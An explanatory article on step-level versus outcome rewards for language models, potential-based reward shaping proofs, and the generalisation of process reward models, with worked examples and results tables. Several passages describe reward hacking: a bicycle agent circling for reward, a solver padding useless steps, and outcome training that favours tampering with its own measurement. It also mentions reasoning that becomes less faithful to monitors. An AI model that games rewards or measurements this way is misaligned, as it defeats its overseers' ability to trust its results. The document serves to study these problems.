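# Do step-by-step rewards teach skills that transfer?

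## Step rewards, answer rewards and what it means for a skill to transfer

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of training an AI model by reward. Outcome supervision rewards the model for its final result, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem, while process supervision rewards it for each step along the way. Developers use both to train language models that reason in writing, produce code or operate software tools. Robot engineers also choose between them.

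Step rewards give a model more to learn from, but a person or program must decide what counts as a step and which steps are good, and that decision may shape what the model learns. If the rewards always divide the task in the same way, the model may learn little beyond that division and then fail on a related task that has to be divided differently.

### How rewards train a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that chooses the next step based on what came before. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to school arithmetic. Their policy takes the problem and the steps so far and produces the next step. The trainer has the policy make many attempts, each a full run from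 the problem to the final answer. The trainer then computes rewards for these attempts and adjusts the model's weights so that whatever received a high reward becomes more likely.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of an attempt deserve credit or blame for its result. It gets harder as attempts get longer. According to Zhang's (2026) survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, an easy school problem takes about 500 tokens, while hard competition mathematics takes 10,000 to more than 30,000. Agents that work with software tools over many turns routinely exceed 100,000. Researchers usually measure a step's credit by its advantage, which is how much better it makes the expected result than the average step from the same point would.

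*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt at a problem against other attempts at the same problem. The trainer samples a group of attempts (64 per question in that paper), subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts that beat the average more likely and those below it less likely. If the only reward is for the final answer, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a useless line in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as a decisive one. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with step rewards, in which the trainer normalises the rewards of all the steps in the group. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and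 the steps after it.

### Two kinds of reward and two meanings of a good step

An outcome reward is given once, for the final result of an attempt. It is called a verifiable reward if a fixed check computes it, by matching a known answer or running tests on a program. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a verifiable reward as 1 when the check passes and 0 otherwise. A process reward, also called a dense or step reward, is a sum of scores r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, one for each step. Each score depends on the problem and the reasoning up to that point.

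Few intermediate steps can be checked by a fixed rule, so developers usually train a second model to judge them. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution by how likely its answer is to be right. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built both at OpenAI. They trained the ORM on solutions that a program had graded by final answer, and the PRM on about 800,000 human labels of single steps. To grade a whole solution with the PRM, they multiplied its estimated probabilities that each step was correct.

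Lightman and colleagues used these judges only to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists such selection as one main use of PRMs and reinforcement learning as the other. The distinction matters for transfer because only reinforcement learning changes the policy. Selection therefore cannot tie the policy's skill to a decomposition, the particular way a trainer divides a task into steps or subgoals for rewarding.

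A step can be good because it is correct, or because it raises the chance that the attempt ends in the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term process reward model (PRM) for a model that evaluates whether the current step is correct, and calls a model that predicts whether the attempt will succeed a value model. The two measures can disagree in either direction. Adding 7 to both sides of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 is correct but doesn't help find the roots. A sign error is incorrect, but the attempt can still end in the right answer if a second sign error cancels the first.

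Which meaning a judge learns depends on where its labels come from. Human labels mostly reflect whether a step is correct, and partly whether it helps reach the solution. Lightman and colleagues let labellers mark a step "neutral" if it was valid but a poor suggestion. Uesato and colleagues asked labellers for the first step that was either incorrect or had to be undone before the correct solution was reachable. Hand labels are expensive, so a common substitute is to have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran eight such completions per step, and in one version they counted the step as correct if any of the eight reached that answer.

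*SCAN* (2025) points out that a judge trained this way estimates the completing model's chance of success, which depends on that model's ability as well as on the step. A sound first step in an unfamiliar method could therefore get a low score because the completing model cannot use the method to finish the solution.

### Why step rewards attract people

Step rewards are attractive in practice because they give denser feedback. When a solution fails, an outcome label shows only that it contains a mistake, while step labels of the kind Lightman and colleagues collected also show where the first mistake is. The gain should be largest on long tasks. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one wrong tool call on its third turn, and an outcome reward gives that call the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

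Safety researchers have further reasons to supervise steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun set them out in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They favour systems built on task decompositions that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. Nobody can measure the outcomes of policy decisions or decades-long forecasts in time to train on them, but a person can judge a reasoning step today. They also argue that training on outcomes will eventually favour whatever raises the measured outcome, including interference with the measurement. A system has no outcome measure to game if the trainer approves steps for sound reasons and never consults such a measure.

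Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction, which might nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, a later shift in their preferences does not change the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not favour actions that cause such shifts.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes objects that the case for process-based supervision confuses a plan to have people approve each proposed step with the hope that the proposals reflect the only reasoning going on inside the system. He accepts that a careful version would avoid rewarding real-world power-seeking, but expects it to make advanced systems much less capable, partly because an auditor who looks at one step lacks the context of the whole project.

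Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that rewarding that reasoning directly might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. They add that such rewards might make models reason in safer ways, and leave the trade-off open.

Ought's argument depends heavily on decomposition. Its central problem is how to divide long tasks into short ones that make sense independently, and whoever divides the tasks also decides what the rewards will favour. Stuhlmüller and Byun allow for a system that divides up tasks itself as it goes, which would reduce the dependence on any one scheme. If the scheme is fixed, whether the skills transfer becomes a pressing question.

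### The worry in one invented example

Suppose a developer trains a model to solve quadratic equations by factoring and rewards three steps: listing pairs of whole numbers whose product is the constant term, picking the pair with the right sum, and writing down the roots. This works on x² − 5x + 6 = 0 because 2 and 3 multiply to 6 and add to 5, so they are the roots. The method fails on x² − 5x + 5 = 0 because no pair of whole numbers multiplies to 5 and adds to 5. The quadratic formula gives the roots, (5 ± √5)/2, or about 3.62 and 1.38. A model rewarded only for right answers might have used the formula.

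A simple calculation shows how the policy could stop using the quadratic formula. Suppose it makes four attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0 in training. In two it factors correctly, in one it applies the formula correctly, and in one it finds the right pair of numbers for factoring but writes down a wrong root.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Points for prescribed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring, right answer | 1 | 3 |
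| Factoring, right answer | 1 | 3 |
| Formula, right answer | 1 | 0 |
| Factoring, wrong answer | 0 | 2 |
| Group average | 0.75 | 2 |

Under the outcome reward, GRPO reinforces the formula exactly as much as factoring. If the trainer uses the step totals instead, the formula attempt is furthest below the average, lower than the attempt with the wrong answer, so training makes the formula rarer. With an extra point for a right answer, the totals become 4, 4, 1 and 2, and the formula attempt still has the lowest.

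The harm here comes from which steps are rewarded. A competent judge that credited any correct step, or any step that raised the chance of success, would have given the formula a high score. An outcome reward could also lead the model to use the formula less, if every training equation factors neatly and the model makes fewer mistakes when factoring.

According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), behaviour that maximises step rewards over a given set of situations also maximises the final outcome if and only if, in each situation, every action that is best for the step rewards is also among the best for the outcome. A step reward for factoring can meet this condition on every equation with whole-number roots and break it on x² − 5x + 5 = 0, which has none, so the reward can be harmless on the whole training set and misleading just outside it. Potential-based shaping, one kind of bonus,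 provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but that guarantee doesn't cover what a model has learned when training stops.

### Three failures that look alike

Transfer is how well a trained policy does on out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, meaning tasks that differ from those it was trained on. Poor results after training with step rewards don't necessarily mean that transfer failed, and the remedy depends on the cause.

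Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. During training, it shows up as a step score that climbs while the share of right answers stalls or falls. The quadratic solver might fill a page with true but useless lines such as x² − 5x + 6 = x² − 5x + 6 and collect a point for each from a judge that checks only correctness. *VeriGate* (2026) describes PRMs as open to hacking because they are learned models, which can be biased or badly calibrated, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to exploit.

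A PRM can misjudge steps in material it wasn't trained on, which is a fault in the PRM rather than the policy. For example, a PRM that has seen only factoring might mark the correct step "the discriminant is 25 − 20 = 5" as a mistake. These errors do harm if developers use the PRM to choose among solutions to new problems, or to keep training the policy on them. Developers can detect the errors by comparing the PRM's scores with careful human labels. If they test the policy by itself and grade only its final answers, the PRM's errors on the test problems cannot affect the result.

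Poor performance on new tasks is a transfer failure only if the policy learned its training tasks, as measured by correct answers as well as step scores. Nearly any model does worse on unfamiliar problems, so a drop alone is weak evidence about step rewards. The relevant comparison is with the same model trained on outcome rewards instead.

### An experiment that would isolate transfer failure

To make that comparison, a researcher could train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with outcome rewards and the other with process rewards. Training would stop once both copies correctly answered the same share of unseen problems like those in training. Otherwise, a gap on new tasks might show only that one copy had learned more. The researcher would then test both copies on tasks that need a different decomposition, using a fixed check on the answers and no PRM.

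For quadratics, the training set would contain equations with whole-number roots, and the test set would contain equations without them. The starting model should already use the formula sometimes, since training cannot suppress a skill the model never had. Sampling many solutions per test equation would help show whether a trained copy had stopped using the formula or only used it less often. It would also help to train a third copy with rewards for the steps of completing the square, a method that works on every quadratic. If that copy solved x² − 5x + 5 = 0 and the factoring copy did not, dense rewards in general would be an unlikely cause of the failure.

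Published experiments contain parts of this design. Uesato and colleagues tested their models on pre-algebra problems from a second collection and saw no clear trend by type of supervision, but they had not chosen those problems to require a different decomposition. *OMEGA* (2025) used a more suitable test. It trained models with GRPO on 1,000 problems that familiar methods can solve, then tested them on problems that look similar but need an unconventional strategy. However, it compared each model before and after training and did not compare two kinds of reward.

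*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varies how much of the reward comes from matching a reasoning trace and how much from getting the final answer right, and measures the effect on four families of logical tasks. When the reward depended only on the answer, the model did worse on abductive tasks, which ask for an explanation of given facts, than it had before reinforcement learning, so rewarding only the answer is not always the safer way to preserve existing skills.

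## A bonus that provably leaves the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers added extra rewards to guide their agents, a practice called reward shaping, long before anyone trained language models to reason. In 1999, three of them proved that one kind of extra reward never changes which policies are best. Developers of step rewards for language models still cite the proof as a reason to think their rewards are safe. But the proof covers only the task the agent trains on, and a policy that is best on that task can still fail on a related one.

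### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and losing nothing on the other half. This is a simple example of reward hacking, because the agent could raise its score forever without reaching the goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use this result to introduce the theorem.

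### The theorem and its proof

At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a and arrives in a new state s′. The environment's dynamics are the rules that determine which state follows. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is usually just below 1, so later rewards count for less. The return of an attempt is the sum of its discounted rewards, and the best policies are those with the highest expected return.

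Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, have the designer assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. It usually expresses a guess about how promising the state is. For each move the agent then receives, on top of the task's own reward, the bonus

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Roughly, the agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves to a less promising one. The theorem holds for any Φ, even a badly chosen one.

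To see why, follow an attempt through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on until it stops in s_T. Its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second. The same happens at every later state, so the sum reduces to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the attempt never stops, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γ^T then shrinks towards zero. This remainder depends only on the starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, and the policies that were best without it are still best.

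Klassen's slides state the same result for single actions. With the bonus, the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtraction is the same for every action available in s, so it cannot change their order. It also preserves differences in return between policies, so a policy whose return is within 0.05 of the best with the bonus is within 0.05 of the best without it.

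A designer can build the division of a task into subgoals into a potential. One of the 1999 experiments used a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, which makes five subgoals. The potential was −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t, where n is the number of subgoals already reached and t is an estimate of the steps the whole task takes. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of t. The state had to record which flags the agent held, because otherwise the potential would not be a function of the state.

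Language models meet that requirement automatically, because the state is the problem plus everything written so far. Any score of a partial solution can serve as Φ, including a score from a PRM, as long as the trainer rewards changes in the score rather than the score itself. Later sections describe the Delta rule for PRM scores and rewards for progress, which both use such changes.

### A corridor, with and without a potential

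Suppose a corridor has four cells in a row: the start, cell A, cell B and the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose also that the designer adds 0.4 for every step forward and subtracts nothing for a step back, as in the bicycle experiment.

An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × (0.4 + 1), or about 1.89. An agent that paces back and forth between the start and cell A collects more, because it gets 0.4 on every second step, which adds up to 0.4/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.11. The best policy walks to cell B, one step short of the goal, and then paces between B and A, which earns about 2.29.

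A potential can encode the same advice by rising 0.4 per cell, from 0 at the start to 0.4 at A and 0.8 at B. It is 0 at the goal because the attempt ends there.

| Move | Flat bonus | Bonus from the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.36 |
| A to B | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32 |
| B to goal | 0.4 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |
| A back to start | 0 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.44 |

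Walking straight to the goal now earns 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.81 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.81, the same as without the bonus. Pacing between the start and A earns 0.36 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0 per round trip. From cell A, the bonus lowers the return for finishing from 0.9 to 0.5 and the return for pacing between A and B from 0 to −0.4. Both fall by 0.4, the potential at A, so finishing still earns 0.9 more than pacing.

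### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows something more about the task, any change to the rewards that isn't of the potential form may make a worse policy look best, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant. In the corridor, a flat bonus of 0.2 per forward step would have been harmless, since finishing stays best for any flat bonus below about 0.27. If the goal were worth 0.5 instead of 1, that limit would fall to about 0.13, and the same bonus would make pacing the best policy. A flat bonus can therefore be safe, but the designer has to check it against the particular task, which isn't necessary with a potential.

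In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterise every change to the reward that preserves the best policies of a given task. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that in any non-trivial environment, some bonuses preserve the best policies but cannot be written as differences of potentials.

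Many useful bonuses come with no guarantee. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for grid puzzles and revise them after short trial runs. On one puzzle, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with it. They point out that even a one-time bonus for picking up a key can change which routes the agent prefers, and that a bonus repeated at each step can favour long attempts. A potential could also reward picking up the key, but it would take that reward back by the end of the attempt.

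### Conditions and extensions

Designers most easily overlook the condition that the potential must be zero wherever an attempt can end. Suppose the corridor also has a trapdoor, one step from the start, that ends the attempt and is worth nothing. If the designer mistakenly gives it a potential of 1, falling through it earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, more than the 0.81 for reaching the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the condition also covers attempts stopped by a time limit. For example, when a language model runs out of tokens halfway through a promising solution, the trainer must set the last potential to zero. Otherwise, the model is rewarded for a solution that looks promising when the tokens run out.

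Without discounting (γ = 1), the telescoped sum does not fade with time. Klassen's slides therefore also require that every policy eventually reaches an end state, whose potential is again zero.

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training. For the sum to telescope, the potential that the trainer subtracts when the agent leaves a state must be the same one it added when the agent entered. If the trainer estimates a state's potential twice, with different random errors, and uses one estimate on entry and the other on exit, the two terms won't fully cancel.

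Preserving the best policy is harder when the potential depends on the action as well as the state. According to Forbes and colleagues, Wiewiora extended the method to such potentials in 2003, but the trainer has to remove the potential from the final values to recover the best policy. A later method for converting any reward into a potential over states, actions and time can change the best policy, although it was meant to preserve it. The researchers who found this flaw proposed fading the bonus to zero before training ends.

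The potential doesn't have to be accurate for the guarantee to hold, which matters when it comes from a trained model. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) relies on this in simulated robot tasks. A small vision-language model compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to the goal, a second model learns a score from those choices, and the score becomes the potential. Earlier work had used such a score directly as the reward, so errors in the labels could teach the robot the wrong task. A wrong score used as a potential can only slow learning. The trainer also recomputes the stored bonuses whenever the score model improves, which keeps the potentials consistent.

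### The same best policy can be fast or slow to learn

Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of each Q(s, a) and correct it with experience. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes exactly the same corrections as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potential added to its estimates. A fixed potential therefore works as a first guess about which states are valuable, and experience can eventually override it.

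How long that takes depends on details the theorem doesn't cover, such as the agent's initial value estimates. In 2025, Müller and Kudenko ran tests on a 25 by 25 grid, using the true value of each state under the best policy as the potential. This potential seems ideal because every best action then earns exactly zero and every other action earns less. When all the initial estimates were 1 or all were −1, the agent hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps. When they were 0, it converged quickly, although its performance took longer to settle.

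Discounting can also turn the bonus into a penalty when the agent makes progress. With γ = 0.9, an agent that moves from a potential of 0.8 to one of 0.85 receives 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.8 = −0.035. When potentials are positive, any improvement smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ is penalized. The agent would still find the best policy in the long run, but the first signal it gets about a small step forward has the wrong sign. A potential that grows exponentially reduces the problem, and Müller and Kudenko used one in their main experiments.

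They also tested shifting the potential of every non-final state by a constant, which cannot change the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, agents learned faster than without shaping when the shift reduced each step's reward or left it unchanged. When the shift increased the reward, their performance stayed close to zero. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, agents solved the task reliably with only two of the tested shifts. The guarantee applies equally to all the potentials tested in each exercise, so it is a poor guide to what an agent will have learned after a realistic amount of training.

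Keeping the guarantee can even reduce performance. Forbes and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are very rare, using a curiosity bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. The plain bonus can lead the agent to take risks for their own sake. Three existing methods prevent such a bonus from changing the best policy, one by subtracting the accumulated bonus at the end of the episode, but none of them beat the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is best, did beat it.

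### A set of best policies, and the one that training finds

The theorem shows that the bonus doesn't change which policies are best for the training task. Training produces one of those policies, or something close to one, and they can behave very differently outside that task.

In the quadratic solver example from the previous section, a policy that always factors and one that always uses the quadratic formula both solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, so both are best under an outcome reward. Both remain best if we add a potential of 0.5, with no discounting, for any partial solution that has listed the factor pairs. A factoring attempt gains 0.5 when it lists the pairs and loses 0.5 by the time it ends, while a formula attempt gains and loses nothing, so both totals are still 1. Only the formula policy also solves x² − 5x + 5 = 0, but nothing in the theorem implies that training will favour it over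 the factoring policy, or the reverse.

The potential could still influence which of them training finds. Wiewiora's result implies that it acts like an initial belief that states with listed factor pairs are valuable. A learner that updates after each step would try factoring more often at first. If it then learned to factor reliably, it would solve every training equation and have no reward-based reason to go back to the formula. Experience corrects an initial belief that lowers the agent's reward, but this one would not lower it until the equations changed.

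Outcome rewards alone leave the same tie, so the choice between factoring and the formula would depend on the model's habits before training and on luck. A potential that favours the steps of completing the square would push the learner towards a method that transfers. The risk to transfer therefore comes from what the potential encodes, and proving that a bonus is potential-based does not reduce that risk.

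### When the environment changes

Developers sometimes reuse a reward to train again in a new environment. The guarantee can then fail, even if the bonus was originally a proper potential difference.

In the corridor, stepping forward from the start leads to cell A and earns a bonus of 0.36. Suppose the developer stores this bonus in a table indexed by state and action. In the original corridor the table and the formula agree, because the state and the action determine the next state. Now suppose the door between the start and cell A jams, and the only way to the goal is a side passage that carries no bonus. Pushing forward leaves the agent at the start, but it still earns 0.36 under the table. Pushing against the door forever is worth 0.36/(1 − 0.9) = 3.6, while the goal is worth at most 1. The formula would give a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 for each push, because it uses the state the agent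 actually ends up in.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) studied this problem for rewards that an algorithm infers from demonstrations. The algorithm cannot easily distinguish the demonstrator's real goal from a shaping bonus, since both explain the same behaviour. Fu et al. call an inferred reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in some range. They argue that the inferred reward must depend only on the current state to remove unwanted shaping. *oIRL* (2020), which builds on their algorithm, describes inferred rewards as usually heavily entangled with the dynamics and therefore not portable.

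The argument applies only if training continues in the new environment, because a finished policy no longer uses any reward. It also matters little for a model that writes plain text, where the next state is always the old text plus whatever the model has just added. It matters more for a model that uses tools, because the result of a search or a program run is part of the environment and can change from one deployment to the next. A judge that scores a tool call before the result comes back is rewarding a state and an action, like the table in the corridor. If the trainer instead computes potentials from the text with the result included, the bonus adjusts when the results change.

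### Whether the guarantee survives GRPO

The theorem assumes a learner that maximises the discounted sum of its rewards. GRPO first normalises the rewards within each group of attempts, and how this affects the guarantee depends on the version of GRPO.

In the simpler version of GRPO, each attempt has one total reward. A proper potential-based bonus without discounting adds −Φ(s₀) to each total. All attempts in a group start from the same problem, so this constant is the same for all of them. Subtracting the group average removes it, and the standard deviation doesn't change. The bonus leaves the best policies unchanged, but only because it has no effect on training. A potential can help GRPO only if the trainer assigns credit to separate steps.

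The step-reward version in *DeepSeekMath* normalises the rewards for all the steps in a group together before summing them. Suppose the potential is an estimated chance of success, and two correct attempts at one problem both start at 0.5 and reach 0.8 just before the final step. One attempt takes two steps and earns 0.3 and 0.2, the 0.2 being the answer's reward of 1 minus the potential of 0.8. The other takes four steps and earns 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Both totals are 0.5, as the theorem requires. The average over all six steps is about 0.17, and subtracting it from every step leaves the short attempt with a total of +0.17 and the long one with −0.17. After division by the standard deviation, the first step of the short attempt has an advantage of about +2.2 and the first step of the long one about −2.2, although the two attempts were equally good.

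Subtracting the average step reward penalizes every step when that average is positive. An outcome reward of 0 or 1 put through the same procedure would also produce this penalty. But if the potential overestimates the chance of success at the start, the average shaped reward turns negative, and subtracting it rewards the model for every extra step. A bonus that is neutral under the theorem can therefore teach a model to write longer or shorter solutions, depending on how high the potential's initial estimate of success is.

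Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this gap in *TACO*. They train a model that answers questions about images and can run code to crop or enlarge part of a picture. The model gives a short answer just before it uses the tool and another after it has considered the result. Each answer scores +1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if unreadable, and the tool call's value is the second score minus the first. They note that this is a potential difference with γ = 1, where the potential is the score of the answer the model would give at that point. They reproduce the telescoping proof but call it "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because they apply the difference to whole attempts under GRPO's normalisation and the short answers only approximate a state's value.

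The approximation is the lesser problem, since the theorem allows any potential. The bigger problem is that *TACO* uses only the middle part of the telescoping sum. A full potential-based bonus would also include the change from the start to the first short answer, and would subtract the last potential at the end. Without those terms, the bonuses no longer add up to a constant. Of two attempts that end with the right answer, one that is wrong before the crop and right after it gets a value of 2, while one that is right throughout gets 0. *TACO* also switches this channel off when the tool call turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the channel doesn't count these losses, as with the bicycle. The final-answer reward still penalises such a call and has more than six times the weight of the tool-value channel, which limits the damage.

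Rewarding the difference between two scores seems to help even without the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. When Feng and colleagues replaced the difference with the sum of the two scores, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. The model could raise the sum by writing its answer early so that both short answers copied it, but this would leave the difference at zero.

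Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim of invariance under GRPO in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. They trained a judge to compare the quality of reasoning in correct solutions, for instance whether it is well organised and free of repetition. In their reinforcement learning, a wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1 depending on the judge's score. They present a theorem that this reward keeps the same best policies as a reward for correctness alone. Their derivation treats the judge's score as a potential but does not set that potential to zero at the end of the solution, and the whole bonus consists of this leftover term.

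The resulting reward ranks correct answers by the judge's score. With scores of 0.3 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, two correct answers earn 0.86 and 0.98. If the model can solve every problem, an optimal policy still always answers correctly, but among the policies that do, only those with the highest-scoring reasoning remain optimal. If the model cannot solve every problem, a less accurate model may earn a higher average reward. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time with scores of 0.3 averages about 0.82, while one that is right 90% of the time with scores of 0.9 averages about 0.88.

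Adding the judge's score nevertheless raised average accuracy on test benchmarks. Across three base models, the gain over training on correctness alone was roughly 2 to 4 points, both in mathematics and in a group of science and general reasoning tests. Some of that gain may reflect faster learning, because the models were not compared at equal training accuracy. The extra reward could make a difference only because it ranked some correct solutions above others. Under the same version of GRPO, with one total per attempt, a bonus that met the theorem's conditions would have cancelled out and had no effect on the model.

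## Step judges for mathematics and how they fare on new material

A PRM can supply the potential for a shaping bonus, or a trainer can use its scores directly as rewards. In both cases it helps to know how good the scores are on material the PRM hasn't seen. Researchers mostly test this by having the PRM pick one of several solutions and grading the final answer with a fixed check. A poor pick then reflects an error by the PRM rather than a badly trained policy.

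### PRM800K and the 2023 comparison

Much of the later work on step judges builds on the experiment by Lightman and colleagues. They published their step labels as PRM800K, which covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions, one step per line, and labellers stopped at the first mistake. OpenAI retrained the PRM between the ten rounds of labelling. Most of the solutions shown to labellers had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest PRM, so it must have misjudged at least one step in each. Only 14% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, but 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

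Multiplying step probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.98, for example, gives a solution a score of about 0.84. Taking the lowest probability instead (0.9 here) worked almost as well. The product slightly favours solutions with fewer steps, because each extra factor below 1 lowers it.

For the main test, the GPT-4 model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had kept out of training. Lightman and colleagues compared the PRM with an ORM and with majority vote, which takes the most common final answer without using a judge. The PRM chose a correct solution on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority vote. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions rose. On the easiest problems, the ORM, unlike the PRM, did slightly worse with more solutions to choose from, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores above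 the correct ones.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the ORM learned from a set of solutions about ten times as large as PRM800K, with no overlap between the two. In a second experiment, smaller judges therefore learned from identical sets of solutions, labelled by the large PRM instead of humans. Judges trained on step labels again chose better than judges trained on outcome labels, at every size of training set.

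OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". This is easy to misread, because only the judge learned from the step labels. The 78.2% result is therefore not evidence about what step rewards teach a policy.

### New exams, same author

Lightman and colleagues also tested the judges on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining, including AP exams (American tests of first-year university material) and the AMC (a mathematics competition for school students). Each judge chose among 100 solutions per question.

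| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224, but the counts for the separate exams add up to 234.)

The PRM came first on every exam, although some margins were small. In physics, its lead over majority vote was about two questions out of 45. Nearly two thirds of its overall lead over majority vote came from the AMC, the exam closest to its training problems. The ORM did worse than majority vote on all three AP exams.

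Lightman and colleagues conclude that the PRM can tolerate "a modest amount of distribution shift". That is a fair description. Chemistry and physics were new subjects for the PRM, but the same GPT-4 model that had written every solution in PRM800K also wrote these solutions, in the same line-by-line format.

Harder problems seem to cause more trouble. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports findings from ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests whether a judge can find the first mistake in a solution. Existing PRMs typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in MATH and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. General language models simply prompted to criticise each step did better.

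### From mathematics to code

A larger change of subject, from mathematics to programming, did surprisingly little harm to a PRM's performance in an experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues (*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, AAAI 2026). They trained two PRMs from the same 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B. One learned from mathematics solutions in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, an automatically labelled set. The other learned from programming problems whose solutions and step labels came from language models. Each PRM then chose among programs written by three other models. The table shows the average results across four programming benchmarks.

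| Model writing the programs | One attempt | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, worse in two, and the same in two. A PRM trained only on mathematics labels could evidently select programs.

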